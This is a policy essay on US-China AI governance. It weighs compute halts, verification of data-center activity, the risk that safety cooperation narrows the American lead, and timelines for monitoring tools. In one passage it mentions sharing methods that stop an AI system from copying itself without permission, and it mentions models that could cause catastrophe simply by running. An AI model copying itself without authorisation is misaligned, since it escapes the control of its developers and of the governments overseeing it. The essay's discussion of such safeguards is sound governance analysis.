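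Supporters of strong limits reply that advice does not stop a dangerous training run. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt has to come before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe just by running. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would take far more intrusive checks. During a delay, chips could also spread and governments could build secret sites. The Center for American Progress argues that efforts to control AI lack time more than money or chips, and that the two countries can gain that time by cooperating.

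A strong limit can also be easier to verify than a mild one. It is fairly easy to confirm by inspection or with a power meter that a data center is switched off, but to show that a busy one ran only approved work, its operator has to account for thousands of chips. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, seeks a middle course with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such an agreement would restrict nobody until a warning sign appeared, but the two sides would have to agree in advance on what counts as one.

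Experts disagree partly about what early measures should lead to. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for a halt does not exist, and their plan starts with confidence-building and transparency measures intended to lead toward one. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay modest. The Institute for Progress recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures, so that governments can make stronger agreements later if they want them. People who expect dangerous systems within a year or two have good reason to find that too slow, while those who expect them much later have good reason to avoid the drawbacks of a halt.

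### Would cooperation help a rival catch up?

Safety and performance research are less separate than Shoker and colleagues claim. Bucknall and colleagues point out that training models on human feedback, a common safety technique, also makes them perform better. The Carnegie Endowment notes that technical research on frontier safety has deeper roots in the United States than in China, so Chinese researchers would probably learn more from an open exchange than American researchers would. If what they learned also improved their models, the American lead would shrink.

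A leader can benefit from making its rival safer. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have threatened Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Sharing a method for keeping an AI system from copying itself without permission might also protect both sides without revealing sensitive capabilities, but sharing a method for drawing out a model's full skill at cyberattacks would not.

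Privacy-preserving tools would let the United States and China check an AI treaty without giving up their secrets, according to an article in Lawfare. But a compute limit could still help the country that is behind, even if it learned nothing from the inspections, because the leader would have to stop while the other caught up to the limit. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Under a joint limit, the United States would give up a lead of roughly that size, which is a large sacrifice only if six months could decide the race.

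### How long the tools would take

Time estimates differ partly because they cover different tools. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start almost immediately, and engineers could probably design and test one version of a secure monitoring processor in less than two years, then add it to existing chips. Harack and colleagues allow five years for rules on data center computing. Both estimates assume a serious effort, and neither group has built the complete system.

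A delay would also change what the tools have to detect. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10^21 within five years to block the same abilities, which is below the level at which they would monitor a run. Even tools finished on schedule could be unable to enforce the limit their designers intended.

Governments could agree to a pause before verification tools are ready, but it would be much more costly. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, expects in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would mean shutting down data centers and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centers reopen for permitted work.
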